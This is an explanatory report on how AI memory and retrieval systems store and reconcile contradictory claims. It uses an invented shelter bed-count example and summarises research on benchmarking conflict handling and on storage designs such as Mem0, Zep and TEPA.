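# How LLM memory and retrieval systems handle contradictory sources, and how to benchmark reconciliation

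## How an AI memory comes to hold contradictory claims

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Training on an enormous body of writing sets the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Those numbers stay fixed until somebody trains the model again, so nothing a user types changes them. Any other information the model needs for an answer must be supplied as text with the question, and the context window limits how much text that can be.

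The limited size of a model's context window rarely causes problems for a single question, but it does over months of work. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes a bare language model as a stateless text generator, meaning that each call starts from nothing. Agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal, now often have histories far too long to fit in one window.

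Engineers usually give a language model outside information through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) or a memory system. RAG fetches passages relevant to a question and has the model answer from them. A memory system extracts notes from conversations or documents, stores them, and supplies some of them to the model when a question comes. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes RAG as centred on retrieval and memory as centred on a life cycle, with decisions about what to store, when to update it, how to resolve conflicts and what to delete. It adds that a system can have a long context window or a good retriever and still lack reliable long-term memory. Both kinds of system inherit disagreements among their sources, but a memory system can also introduce new contradictions because it rewrites what it takes in.

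### One fact on its way through

Han and colleagues find five recurring operations in memory systems, from constructing memories to governing them. Four stages are enough to follow a single fact: extraction, storage, retrieval and answer. The first two happen at write time, when information enters the memory, and the last two at answer time, when someone asks a question.

The following invented example is used throughout. A caseworker at a housing charity uses an assistant with a memory. In March she gives it the city's directory of shelters, where one line reads "Alder Street shelter: 40 beds, city count of 1 March".

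At extraction the software, often a language model told to pick out what is worth keeping, turns this line into a note. The note may keep everything in the line, or it may be as short as "Alder Street shelter has 40 beds". The short note is still a claim, a statement that gives a value (40) for some attribute (number of beds) of some subject (the shelter). But it has lost its provenance, the record of where the claim came from, who made it and when, and no later stage can recover that unless the system also kept the original. According to *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (Nguyen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), designs that keep the original evidence need more storage, while designs built on short extracted facts are compact but risk passing on extraction errors.

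A lost qualifier can do as much harm as a lost date. Grush (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time*, describes running a mock investment exercise with a chatbot and telling it the exercise was just for fun. Almost six months later, when Grush was planning real investments, the chatbot brought up one of the stocks from the exercise and reported how much it had risen. An outside observer can't tell which stage dropped the qualifier, though extraction is an obvious candidate.

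In November a second document arrives that gives Alder Street 60 beds. Systems differ widely in what they do with the note they already hold. The easiest option is to do nothing, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that raw dialogue logs and plain summaries leave contradictions implicit, with both claims stored but nothing linking them.

ChatGPT's first memory feature, from April 2024, kept a list of separate saved notes that could contradict one another. Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* quotes an OpenAI help text that says so and gives the example of "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle". OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the June 2026 announcement of a successor, describes a background process that rewrites notes as time passes, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026".

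The same fact is often stored in several places, so a user who corrects one copy can easily leave another unchanged. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, and a saved memory can remain after the chat it came from is gone.

Storing a note does not put it in the model's input either. As AI Engineer's *Agent memory* explains, the application must retrieve the note and include it in the input for that call. A common method is similarity search. The software converts the question and every note into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings, and retrieves the few notes closest to the question. The notes that give Alder Street 40 beds and 60 beds differ only in that number, so both are about equally close to the question "How many beds does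 Alder Street have?", and closeness doesn't show which is true. If there is room for both, the software usually retrieves both. If it takes only the top result, or other notes take the place of one of the pair, the model answers from an input with no sign of disagreement.

At the last stage, the model receives the question, the retrieved notes and any instructions from the developer, then produces an answer. The instructions may not mention contradictions.

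A system can give an outdated answer without holding contradictory claims. The Markup's *California colleges spend millions on faulty AI systems* (2026) found that East Los Angeles College's chatbot named the wrong president, a man who had left the post the year before. The bot relied on a library of questions that staff maintained by hand and reviewed at least once or twice a year, and quite possibly the library did not include the successor's name. If so, the bot needed fresher data, and better handling of contradictions would not have helped.

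### What 40 and 60 can mean

Claims about the same attribute conflict when they cannot all guide the answer to the same question. The two bed counts conflict once the caseworker asks how many beds the shelter has. The answer she should get depends on the dates, sources and conditions attached to the counts. Four versions of the Alder Street file follow.

| What happened | Source for 40 | Source for 60 | The facts |
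|---|---|---|---|
| Update | City count, 1 March | Operator's notice, 10 November: a new floor has opened | 60 now, 40 until November |
| Error | City count, 1 March | News article, 10 November; the paper later prints a correction | 40 all along |
| Seasonal capacity | Operator's schedule for April to October | Operator's schedule for November to March | Both, each in its own months |
| Open dispute | City count, 10 November | Operator's count, 10 November | Unknown until someone checks |

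Terse extraction reduces each of the four files to the same two notes, one with 40 and one with 60. A system that stored nothing else can only guess or apply a fixed rule. The most tempting rule is latest-write, which treats the most recently stored claim as true. It handles the update correctly, but with the news article it picks the false figure, and with the seasonal schedules it is right all winter and wrong from April. In the dispute, it picks a side based only on which document arrived later.

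Nguyen and colleagues make much the same point about personal memories. They distinguish a newer state that replaces an older one, a correction of something that was wrong, and two states that hold in different contexts, and they warn against applying a single newest-wins rule to all three. Their list leaves out open disputes, presumably because a user is normally the authority on his or her own life, but no such authority exists for documents by rival authors.

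Real shelter figures diverge like this even without AI. Khouri and Smith (2025) reported in *Botched data on shelters aggravate homeless crisis* that in early August 2025, the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority's data showed 2 of 88 beds occupied at a shelter in East Hollywood. Internal data from PATH, the nonprofit that runs the shelter, showed 84 filled, and PATH called the official figure wrong. If PATH was right, an assistant that saw only the official figure could send dozens of people to a shelter with four free beds.

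### Four ways to fail

Silent overwriting means replacing or discarding one claim without keeping a record or telling the user that sources disagreed. In the shelter example, the memory holds the count of 60 beds and no record of the 40. If the shelter really did expand, tonight's answer is correct, so the failure is hard to notice. It becomes apparent when the caseworker asks how many beds there were last spring, or when the 60 turns out to be a misprint and the earlier count can't be recovered.

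Blending merges conflicting claims into a statement that no source made. If one source says 40 beds and another says 60, a crude blend is "50 beds" and a vaguer one is "roughly 40 to 60 beds". An answer of "40 in summer and 60 in winter" is fine if the sources give those conditions. If the model invented the seasons to make both numbers fit, the answer is also a blend, and a more dangerous one because it looks like careful work. Opinions can be blended too. Grush warns that when a user's religious beliefs change, a chatbot may retain the old views alongside the new and produce "an awkward mix of both viewpoints".

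A contradiction is unflagged when the conflicting claims stay in the store or the answer and nothing marks them as conflicting. The assistant gives 40 today and 60 tomorrow, depending on how the caseworker phrased the question and which note the search ranked first. Either answer looks sound on its own, so someone who asks only once cannot catch the contradiction. Grush describes the same problem with instructions. When a writer's style guide changes, the chatbot keeps the old editing rule beside the new one, and its edits switch back and forth between the two.

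Needless hedging is the opposite mistake. The operator's notice is dated and explains the new floor, and nobody contests it, but the assistant still replies that sources differ and the shelter may have 40 or 60 beds. That is little help to someone who has to place a family tonight. A system that hedges on every question will also rarely commit the other three failures, so a test that counts only those would rank it near the top.

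The caseworker needs the system to reconcile the claims. Depending on the kind of conflict, reconciliation means choosing one claim and giving a reason, stating the conditions under which each claim holds, reporting the disagreement, or asking for clarification.

### Texts against texts, and texts against training

Alder Street is a clean example partly because the shelter is invented, so no model learned about it in training. If it were famous and thousands of web pages in the training data listed 40 beds, a retrieved document listing 60 would conflict with the number stored in the model's parameters, even if all the texts in the store agreed with each other.

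Researchers commonly sort these cases using a taxonomy from 2024, which *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) restates. In a context-memory conflict, the text in the model's input contradicts what the model learned in training. In an inter-context conflict, pieces of the input contradict each other. In an intra-memory conflict, the contradiction is within the model itself, and it shows when the model gives different answers to differently worded versions of the same question.

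In this taxonomy, "memory" means the model's parameters. A note from a memory system counts as context because it reaches the model as part of its input. Two conflicting notes about Alder Street are therefore an inter-context conflict, as are two conflicting passages in a RAG system. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) lists noise, outdated documents and deliberate misinformation as sources of such conflicts. It also studies conflicts between an agent's stored memory and a written procedure that tells the agent how to do a task.

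From here on, this report focuses mainly on conflicts among stored or retrieved texts. Builders can do the most about these conflicts because a text can carry a date and a source, which ordinary software can compare. Learned knowledge has no such labels, and its influence is hard to change from inside the model. *Memory vs. Context?* cites work on attention heads, which are model components that pass information between positions in the text. Some heads promote the input and others promote learned knowledge, but they can swap roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly, so adjusting a single head may not steer the model reliably.

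A user often cannot tell which kind of conflict caused a bad answer. In October 2025, The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* reported an example from a study by European public broadcasters: ChatGPT named Pope Francis as the current pope several months after his death. The model could have given the same answer because it relied on its training despite having newer text, because a search returned an old article, or because it had no newer text at all.

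### What a wrong answer can cost

A memory that handles change badly can be worse than none. In a test reported in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* (Bronsdon, 2026), an agent whose memory only added new entries scored 0.21 after the facts changed, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31. A store that followed the latest-write rule did no better than the one that only added entries.

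The best-documented consumer case comes from *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. The chatbot's design is unknown, and it may not have used a language model, but the contradiction was still between two pieces of text. After a grandmother's death in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that travellers who had already flown could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The same reply linked to the airline's bereavement page, which ruled out requests made after travel, but didn't mention that the two disagreed.

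Moffatt relied on the chatbot, paid $1,630.36 for two flights and applied for the refund within days. Air Canada refused it. The airline argued that the correct information was available elsewhere on its site. The tribunal said Air Canada had not explained why the linked page was inherently more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. It awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, plus interest and fees.

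## Deciding what a good response is for each kind of conflict

Scoring an answer to "How many beds does Alder Street have?" requires first deciding what the system should have said, which depends on why its sources disagree. Earlier research mostly proposed remedies for one cause at a time, such as stale pages or debatable questions. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, June 2025) sorts the disagreements a web search can return into five classes and gives each class its own expected response. The paper also introduces CONFLICTS, a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with an agreed way of scoring the answers).

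### Five classes for retrieved documents

**No conflict.** The sources give the same answer, perhaps in different words or with different amounts of detail. Suppose the question is when the Titanic set sail. One page gives Wednesday 10 April 1912 and another gives April 1912. A third page reports that the ship anchored at Queenstown on 11 April, which is on topic but doesn't answer the question, so it creates no conflict. The system should answer directly, without alternative views or expressions of doubt.

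**Complementary information.** The answers differ, but one person could accept all of them. For example, the biggest airport is King Fahd International in Saudi Arabia by land area and Hartsfield-Jackson in Atlanta by passenger numbers. A good response gives both and explains the two measures, without presenting them as a debate.

**Conflicting opinions or research outcomes.** The sources give incompatible answers to a question that is subjective or that research has not settled, such as whether fasting benefits people with diabetes. The response should say that the sources disagree and summarise each side neutrally.

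**Outdated information** causes a conflict when the true answer has changed since some of the sources were written. For example, pages on how many people have visited the International Space Station gave 258 as of May 2022 and 279 as of March 2024. The response should give the newest figure first and may mention older figures if it identifies them as older. One response failed because it presented 258 and "over 260" as competing answers.

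In a **misinformation** conflict, at least one source is probably wrong. For example, season 5 of the television series *Prison Break* premiered on 4 April 2017, but one page gave the date as 30 May, the day the season ended. The response should leave out the wrong date.

Complementary information and conflicting opinions are the hardest classes to tell apart. Cattan and colleagues had the people labeling their data ask whether the same person could plausibly agree with every source. If so, the sources are complementary and the response should merge them into one account; otherwise, it should state the disagreement explicitly.

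### Where the labels came from

The benchmark has 458 queries, with an average of 9.2 Google results each, drawn from five existing collections whose questions tend to provoke disagreement. Cattan and colleagues added the most relevant passage of each page, a few hundred words long, because search snippets alone were misleading. For "When did Toyota first come?", the snippets gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, and only the full articles showed that the dates referred to different events in the company's history.

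Two annotators with linguistic expertise labelled each query independently and then discussed their differences, and a third expert reviewed the result. The annotators could also see a short machine-written answer for each page, which they were free to ignore. They never used the "other" category available to them. When a category implied a single right answer, they recorded it.

Cattan and colleagues found 161 queries with no conflict, 115 with complementary information, 115 with conflicting opinions, 62 with outdated information and 5 with misinformation. These proportions reflect how the team chose its queries, so they don't show how often each kind occurs in ordinary searches. Five cases are far too few to measure how a system handles false sources. The team attributes the shortage to search engines keeping unreliable pages out of the top results. A memory system has no such filter for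 a user's typing errors, so false claims may not be as rare there.

### Right answers in the wrong kind of response

The team measured expected behaviour, answer recall and factual grounding. For expected behaviour, a second language model judged whether each response did what its class of conflict requires, and it agreed with human raters on 89 of 100 checked examples. Answer recall is the share of responses that include the right answer. Factual grounding is the share of a response's factual sentences that the search results support.

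With a plain prompt, the models of the time showed the expected behaviour in 59.4% (Gemma 3 27B) to 68.3% (Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning) of cases, with GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5 72B and Gemini 2.0 Flash in between. The same responses scored higher on answer recall (87% to 92%) and grounding (90% to 99%).

Recall looks so much better partly because it covers only half the benchmark. It can be measured only on the 228 queries with a single right answer, which excludes the 230 with complementary information or conflicting opinions. Even among the 228, a response passes if it includes the right answer, whatever else it includes. One response on *Prison Break* stated that the season premiered on 4 April and that it "was released on May 30". It could pass on both recall and grounding, because it contained the correct date and a page supported each sentence, but a reader would still not know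 when the season came out.

The breakdown by class shows where Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning failed. The figures are percentages of responses with the expected behaviour.

| Class | Plain prompt | Model predicts the class first | True class supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4 | 74.7 | 90.1 |
| Complementary information | 83.3 | 83.3 | 94.7 |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74.2 | 75.8 | 80.3 |
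| Conflicting opinions | 36.2 | 73.3 | 87.9 |

Conflicting opinions make up a quarter of the queries and, by these figures, about half of this model's failures under the plain prompt. In the 40 failed responses that Cattan and colleagues read, the model answered contested questions with only one viewpoint or strongly favoured one of several. It tended to hedge on questions with no conflict or with outdated sources, and it often gave only one answer to questions with several valid, complementary answers.

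Telling the models the true class raised expected behaviour by 24 points on average, so they could mostly write the right kind of response once they knew the class. Identifying the class was harder, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got it right for 65.3% of queries. Having a model predict the class before answering raised expected behaviour by only 9 points on average. Even with the true class, expected behaviour improved least for outdated information and misinformation, from 74.2% to 80.3%. This makes sense, because a model told that some page is stale or false still has to work out which one.

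### A rerun with newer models

Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues repeated much of this in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (October 2026). On the same 406 queries, Gemini 3.8 Flash identified the class of conflict 70.0% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 61.3%. On the full set, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 60.7%, below its previously published 65.3%, perhaps because Google had since changed the hosted version.

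The benefit of knowing the class shrank in the rerun. Without extended reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 65.7% to 88.0% in the original study when given the true class, but from 87.9% to 95.3% in the rerun. Khatri and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to their judge, which rated answers more generously. Under a second judge, the gain was from 91.1% to 96.8%. The true class helped under both judges, but a class predicted by Gemini 2.5 Flash helped under only one. The 24-point gain is best read as a result about particular models and a particular judge, and a team building its own test should expect a different number.

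Khatri and colleagues also created the missing misinformation cases by rewriting one page for each of 96 no-conflict queries so that it stated a plausible wrong answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled 52.1% of the altered sets and 3.1% of the originals as misinformation. Removing every publication date made no significant difference to accuracy. The models seemed to recognise old pages from phrases like "former" or "as of". A memory note such as "Alder Street shelter has 40 beds" has no such wording, so this result probably doesn't apply to a store of short notes.

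### Classes that personal memory adds

The five classes describe web pages, which strangers wrote about the world. A memory of one user's life needs at least three more.

One kind of conflict is the false correction of a stable fact. *MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separates true updates from later contradictions that are false and should not overwrite what the system already knows. If the caseworker has told her assistant that she works from the north office, and months later she pastes in a colleague's email that reads "I'm at the south office", the system should keep "north". A genuine correction is also a later statement that contradicts an earlier one, so the test material has to contain something that distinguishes the two, such as a different speaker or the words "I gave you the wrong office".

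Values that hold under different conditions also need their own class. They resemble complementary information, but the right response depends more on the question. Tao and colleagues require a memory to be valid in time, correct and applicable to the query. Suppose the caseworker prefers phone calls for urgent cases and email for everything else. If a user asks how to reach her about an urgent case, the system should answer "phone". It should list both preferences only if the user doesn't say whether the case is urgent.

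Finally, the evidence may not settle the conflict. In *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built TANGLE, a benchmark of conflicts that stay open because context is missing, the user's habits keep changing back and forth, or nobody knows which source has authority. They argue that a test with one correct answer per question rewards overconfidence in such cases. Besides committing to an answer, a system can give a conditional answer, ask the user, defer, or suggest something the user can easily undo.

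Cattan and colleagues left clarifying questions out of CONFLICTS because they wanted one general approach for every kind of conflict. Leaving them out suits a search engine better than a personal assistant, whose user is already in the conversation and often knows the answer.

An update can also be implicit, as when a user mentions a new city without saying that the old address no longer applies. STALE, another 2026 benchmark, focuses on these cases. They still count as outdated information because the expected response is the same.

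### When should a system mention a disagreement?

A table of expected responses is only as good as its labels, and some labels are debatable. In their instructions to the models, Cattan and colleagues give a page that names Tel Aviv as Israel's capital as the example of misinformation. Israel's government sits in Jerusalem, but most countries do not recognise the city as the capital, so a different annotator could reasonably call the question contested. The scheme also allows only one label per query, although a single search can return both a stale page and a false one. Models label even less consistently. When Khatri and colleagues shuffled the order of the results, Gemini 3.8 Flash changed its label on 9.4% of queries, compared with 3.4% when they reran the same input.

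Some mislabelling is harmless, though. Outdated information and misinformation both require the system to pick the correct claim, so confusing them often leaves the expected answer unchanged, whereas confusing a settled fact with a matter of opinion changes it completely. People also agree fairly well once the class is fixed. Two annotators working for Khatri and colleagues judged whether each of 100 answers followed the expected behaviour and agreed on 92, though some of that agreement is chance because most of the answers passed. A test builder can have two people label each item and, if they still disagree after discussion, either accept both responses or drop the item.

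A more serious objection is that a neutral summary can create false balance. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) describes this as presenting opposing views as equally credible when the evidence or a clear consensus favours one. It traces the habit to a decent journalistic instinct that reporters misapply to checkable facts, and adds that a false position can sway readers even when a fact-check accompanies it. The taxonomy guards against this by requiring systems to drop misinformation, but that protection fails whenever a system classifies a settled question as a matter of opinion. The protection is also weak within the opinion class, which includes research findings as well as matters of taste. If a large, careful trial and a small, poor one disagree, a summary that gives them equal space misleads the reader.

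The better rule is to weigh the sides and show the reasons. OpenAI (2025) instructs its models, in its Model Spec, to give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and evidential support, and to answer plainly where no valid opposing perspective exists. Users seem to want something similar. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, surveyed 299 users of language models in the United States. Most agreed that a model should change its answer more for a reliable source than for an unreliable one, and most said they would trust a model less if it didn't.

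Models may not do that weighing well. Ashkinaze and colleagues asked 13 models, GPT-5 among the newest, for a number, told them that a named news site gave a different one, and measured how far each answer moved. Across nearly 670,000 trials, the models barely distinguished reliable sites from unreliable ones. A site's popularity influenced them about twice as much as its reliability, though both effects were small. Without guidance, a model may therefore favour the more famous source. Simple instructions, such as having the model rate a source's reliability first, improved the results. Khatri and colleagues warn that people could misuse inexpensive conflict classifiers to suppress minority viewpoints. A test's expected response should therefore record how strong each side's evidence is, so that a scorer can penalise both a lopsided summary and an artificially even one.

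Documents often disagree about minor details, and a caseworker who is notified of every discrepancy will soon skip the notices. A notice may not help even when she does read it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received advice from an AI that combined several kinds of input, and some of them could see what each kind suggested on its own. Seeing agreement made people follow the advice more, but seeing disagreement did not change their decisions. The experiment concerned one system's separate outputs rather than documents by different authors, so it is only indirect evidence about retrieval, but it gives some reason to doubt that telling readers "sources differ" is enough. A useful notice probably has to explain the basis for each claim and what the reader could do about the conflict.

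Failing to mention a conflict can also harm users. Air Canada's customer had two contradictory texts and no warning about the conflict. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) compared these two kinds of answer box, which appear at the top of Google's results, on questions about baby care and pregnancy. When both appeared, they contradicted each other in 32% to 41% of cases, depending on how much of the text was compared. The study argues that such contradictions make people search further and may delay urgent decisions, although it did not measure either effect.

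OpenAI offers a workable rule: express uncertainty when doing so would, or should, change what the user does. The Model Spec also ranks outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking gives no distances between the steps, so a builder has to supply them. Let *p* be the probability that the system's preferred claim is correct, *c* the cost of a caveat on a correct answer, and *b* the benefit of a caveat on a wrong one. Adding the caveat pays when

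(1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c*, which is the same as *p* < *b* / (*b* + *c*).

If a caveat on a wrong answer does nine times as much good as a needless one does harm, the system should add it whenever its confidence is below 90%. For a caseworker about to send a family across town at night, *b* is large and the threshold is high. For someone who wants a rough figure for a newsletter, *b* may be no larger than *c*, and the system can omit the caveat whenever its confidence is above 50%. The estimate of *p* may be poor, which is a reason to set the threshold somewhat higher when the stakes are high.

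Deciding whether to ask the user a question works in much the same way. OpenAI tells its models to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking the user. If a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the model should assume they mean Rochester, New York, say so, and let them correct it. If a user asks for the roster of "the giants" without indicating which team, the model should ask which one they mean or cover them all.

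### The decision table

The table below applies this to Alder Street. On 20 November the caseworker asks "How many beds does Alder Street have?", except in the row on conflicting opinions, where she asks how many people the building can safely house.

| Kind of conflict | What the file contains | Expected response | A good answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | The 60 belongs to a different shelter, on Alder Avenue | Answer directly, without a caveat | "40." |
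| Complementary information | One list counts 40 beds for single adults; another counts all 60 beds, including those for families | Combine the claims and explain what each one counts | "60, of which 40 are for single adults." |
| Outdated information | City count of 1 March gives 40; operator's notice of 10 November announces a new floor and gives 60 | Give the current value; mention the old one only if it helps | "60, since a new floor opened this month." |
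| Misinformation | City count gives 40; a news article gives 60, and the paper later corrects it | Leave the false claim out | "40." |
| False correction of a stable fact | City count gives 40; in a later chat the caseworker mentions "Alder Street's 60 beds" while plainly describing another shelter | Keep the stable fact; ask if the slip is not plain | "40." |
| Values under different conditions | Operator's schedules give 40 for April to October and 60 for November to March | Give the value that fits the question; state both if the question leaves the condition open | "60 until the end of March." |
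| Conflicting opinions | Two fire-safety engineers disagree about whether the building can safely house 40 people or 60 | Report the disagreement and weigh each side by its evidence | "The engineers disagree. One says 40 because there is a single staircase; the other says 60 because of the new sprinklers." |
| Evidence cannot settle it | City and operator both counted on 10 November and got 40 and 60 | Report both with their sources, and name what would settle it | "The city counted 40 and the operator 60 on the same day. Call before you send anyone." |

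Each row gives the right response to one question, and another question about the same file may need a different response. If the caseworker asks how many beds the shelter had last March, the correct answer changes to 40 in the row on outdated information and remains 40 in the row on misinformation. A test that also includes questions about the past can therefore detect a system that has recorded a real update as the correction of an error.

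## How memory stores overwrite, merge or keep conflicting claims

A system can give the answers in the decision table only if its store still holds the information they need. That depends on how the system handled the second document when it arrived, perhaps months before anyone asked a question. *Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026) sorts existing designs by whether the software settles the current value when a document arrives or when someone asks, and by whether it keeps or erases the old value.

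The table shows how six storage rules handle the Alder Street example. The store already holds "40 beds" when "60 beds" arrives. The third column shows what happens if the 60 came from a news article and the newspaper later withdraws the figure without giving the correct one.

| Storage rule | Store after "60 beds" arrives | If the paper withdraws the 60 | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Append everything | Both notes, unlinked | 40 is still there, but nothing marks it as the value to return to | A growing store; the model must work out the order for every answer |
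| Let a model add, update, delete or ignore | Often one note, depending on the model's choice | 40 is gone if the model replaced or deleted it | A model's decision on every new fact |
| Close the old fact's validity period | 40 until 10 November, 60 since then | 40 is on file as a past value that someone must reopen | Several model calls per document |
| Rewrite a summary | One paragraph in new words | 40 survives only if the summary mentions it or the system kept the documents | A model call per rewrite; errors that build up |
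| Keep both as an explicit conflict | Both claims, marked as conflicting | Retracting the 60 leaves the 40 standing alone | Hand-written rules for each attribute; a decision at every reading |
| Name a current value and link it to the old one | 60, with a link to the 40 it replaced | The software follows the link back to 40 | Extraction good enough to match each new fact to the old one |

### Appending everything

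The simplest software adds the new note and keeps the old one unchanged. This loses no information beyond what extraction already dropped, but every later answer depends on the model picking the right note from those it receives.

That can go badly even when the right note is there. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026), the model Qwen2.5 correctly answered 19 of 100 questions about updated facts with no memory, 37 with the full history, and 97 when it saw only the current statement. The experimenters used the answer key to pick that statement, and the prompts differed, so 97 is closer to an upper bound than to a realistic goal. The full history also covered many other facts, so outdated values don't explain the whole gap between 37 and 97.

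Qin and Lu tested repeated updates in more detail. In a simulated household, notes recorded an object moving one, two, four or eight times, mixed with notes about four other objects. A small model, Qwen3-4B, received the ten notes most similar to the question and had to say where the object was now. Its accuracy was 100% after one move, 72.9% after two, 42.9% after four and 25.0% after eight. The search almost always found the right notes, but the model failed to work out their order, which a similarity search ignores. Numbering the notes by arrival raised accuracy after eight moves to 64.3%. A model with 35 billion parameters reached only 33.6% without the numbering.

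Any append-only store should number its entries in order of arrival, which is easy to do. On a stream of 455 invented facts, in which later facts overwrote many earlier ones, this numbering raised accuracy on simple questions from 71% to 94%, about the same as the far more elaborate design that Qin and Lu propose. It didn't help with questions that chain several facts together, where the model has to find the current value again at each step. On those questions, the numbered notes scored 14% and the elaborate design scored 41%.

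### When a memory is worse than none

*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports the test mentioned earlier, in which an agent did worse with an append-only memory than with none. The agent worked through 160 tasks, choosing a tool for each and recording what happened, and the team repeated this with 50 random seeds. In the third quarter of each run (40 tasks), the tools that used to work were wrong, and nothing in the task revealed the change. The agent succeeded on 21.0% of these tasks with an append-only memory and on 30.9% with none. A version that ran real tools on real files gave almost the same figures, 20.3% and 29.8%.

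The paper gives a simple condition for this kind of harm. Let ξ be the probability that the search returns the outdated value, η the probability that the agent then follows it, and *b* the benefit of whatever current information the memory also supplies. The memory does worse than none when

ξ × η > *b*.

If the search returns the old value 80% of the time and the agent follows it half of those times, the rest of the memory has to add 40 percentage points to break even.

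Latest-write memory also scored 0.210, but that result hardly applies to a store of documents. The latest-write store recorded only successes, and after the change the agent kept retrieving the old tool and failing, so it seldom had anything new to record. When a stream of text explicitly stated each new value, latest-write scored 0.890 and append-only 0.583. The tool experiments also used a deterministic program to make the choices instead of a language model.

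Zhou and colleagues' own system, TEPA, scored 0.950 during the reversal. It counts how often later evidence supports a record (*s*) and how often it contradicts it (*f*), and estimates the chance that the record still holds as (*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2). After at least five observations, TEPA stops using any record whose estimate falls below 0.3. For example, it would remove a record with one confirmation and five contradictions, which has an estimate of 0.25. A run of recent contradictions can remove a record sooner. TEPA archives removed records and can restore them if later evidence supports them again.

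All of this requires the software to detect when two pieces of evidence concern the same attribute. When the team corrupted 20% of the labels identifying the attribute, the success rate fell to 0.777. In a separate test on users' changing preferences, even the best version of TEPA did no better over the whole run than an agent with no memory.

### Letting a model choose

Mem0 is a commercial memory system with an open-source version. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes the original design, in which a language model decides what happens to each new fact. Suppose the caseworker tells her assistant about the operator's notice. A model extracts the facts worth keeping, and the software looks up the ten most similar notes for each one. The model then chooses whether to add the fact as a new note, update an existing note, delete a note that the fact contradicts, or do nothing.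 The experiments used GPT-4o-mini throughout.

For Alder Street, "add" leaves both numbers in the store and "do nothing" loses the 60. "Update" replaces a note only if the new fact contains more information, and "60 beds" alone doesn't. "Delete" is meant for contradictions, but in the published algorithm it removes the 40 without adding the 60, leaving no bed count in the store. The released software may well have handled this better, but this is worth checking before copying the design. The question-answering prompt also included an instruction to apply the latest-write rule to contradictory memories.

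Deleting an old value causes harm only if it is needed later. Qin and Lu tested this with a false report that an object had moved, followed by a retraction that identified the mistake but not the true location. Their own system restored the correct location every time when it kept old values, and never when they set it to delete them.

Mem0 mostly avoided the problem by accident, because it acted on the false report in only 8.6% of the 140 cases. Failing to act is also a weakness when facts do change. Mem0 gave an outdated value for 43.8% of questions about overwritten facts on the shortest stream of changing facts, and for 59.2% on the longest. However, Qin and Lu ran it on a small model and acknowledge that it was built for conversations, not streams of bare facts.

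Mem0 has since abandoned the design in its 2025 paper. *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) explains that overwriting sometimes erased key information and that deletion sometimes removed facts that mattered later. The new version only adds facts. According to Mem0's *Platform* migration guide, when a user moves from New York to San Francisco, the store keeps both facts, and retrieval is supposed to rank the current one higher. Mem0's *Open Source* migration guide describes the same change for people who run the software themselves.

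The change cut extraction time from about two seconds to one. Mem0's score for updated facts on LongMemEval, a benchmark of long chat histories, rose from 79.5 to 93.6. The release also overhauled retrieval, so the gain can't all be due to keeping old facts. On BEAM, a benchmark with much longer histories, Mem0 scored 35.7 for resolving contradictions at one million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), its lowest score in ten categories. At ten million tokens, it scored 32.5. Mem0 now keeps both bed counts, but it evidently still handles such contradictions poorly when answering questions.

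### Closing the old fact's validity period

Zep, a competing product, keeps old facts and dates them. *Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) describes the product's Graphiti software, which builds a knowledge graph, a network whose points stand for things such as the shelter and whose links stand for facts about them. Each fact has four timestamps: when it became true, when it stopped being true, when the system recorded it, and when the system marked it as no longer valid. This bi-temporal record lets a system distinguish "the shelter had 40 beds in June" from "in June our records listed 40 beds".

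When the operator's notice arrives, Graphiti stores the original text and has a model extract the fact that the shelter has had 60 beds since 10 November. A model then compares this with related facts in the graph. If it finds a contradiction and the two periods overlap, the software ends the old fact's period when the new one begins. The 40-bed figure now applies from 1 March to 10 November, so the system can still answer a question about last spring. Zep's *What Is a Temporal Knowledge Graph?* likewise describes superseded facts as invalidated rather than deleted.

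This is the right treatment for the new floor. It can also handle the seasonal schedules if the model extracts both date ranges, since April to October doesn't overlap with November to March. However, one start date and one end date can't represent a schedule that repeats every winter.

Graphiti has more trouble with the false news article and the open dispute, because it always gives newer information priority. In Qin and Lu's retraction test, it never restored the true value, even though that value was still stored in every case, because it has no operation for reopening a closed fact. When two reports disagreed and nothing showed which was right, it usually closed one anyway. A developer could repair such cases from the stored original texts, but would have to write the code to do it.

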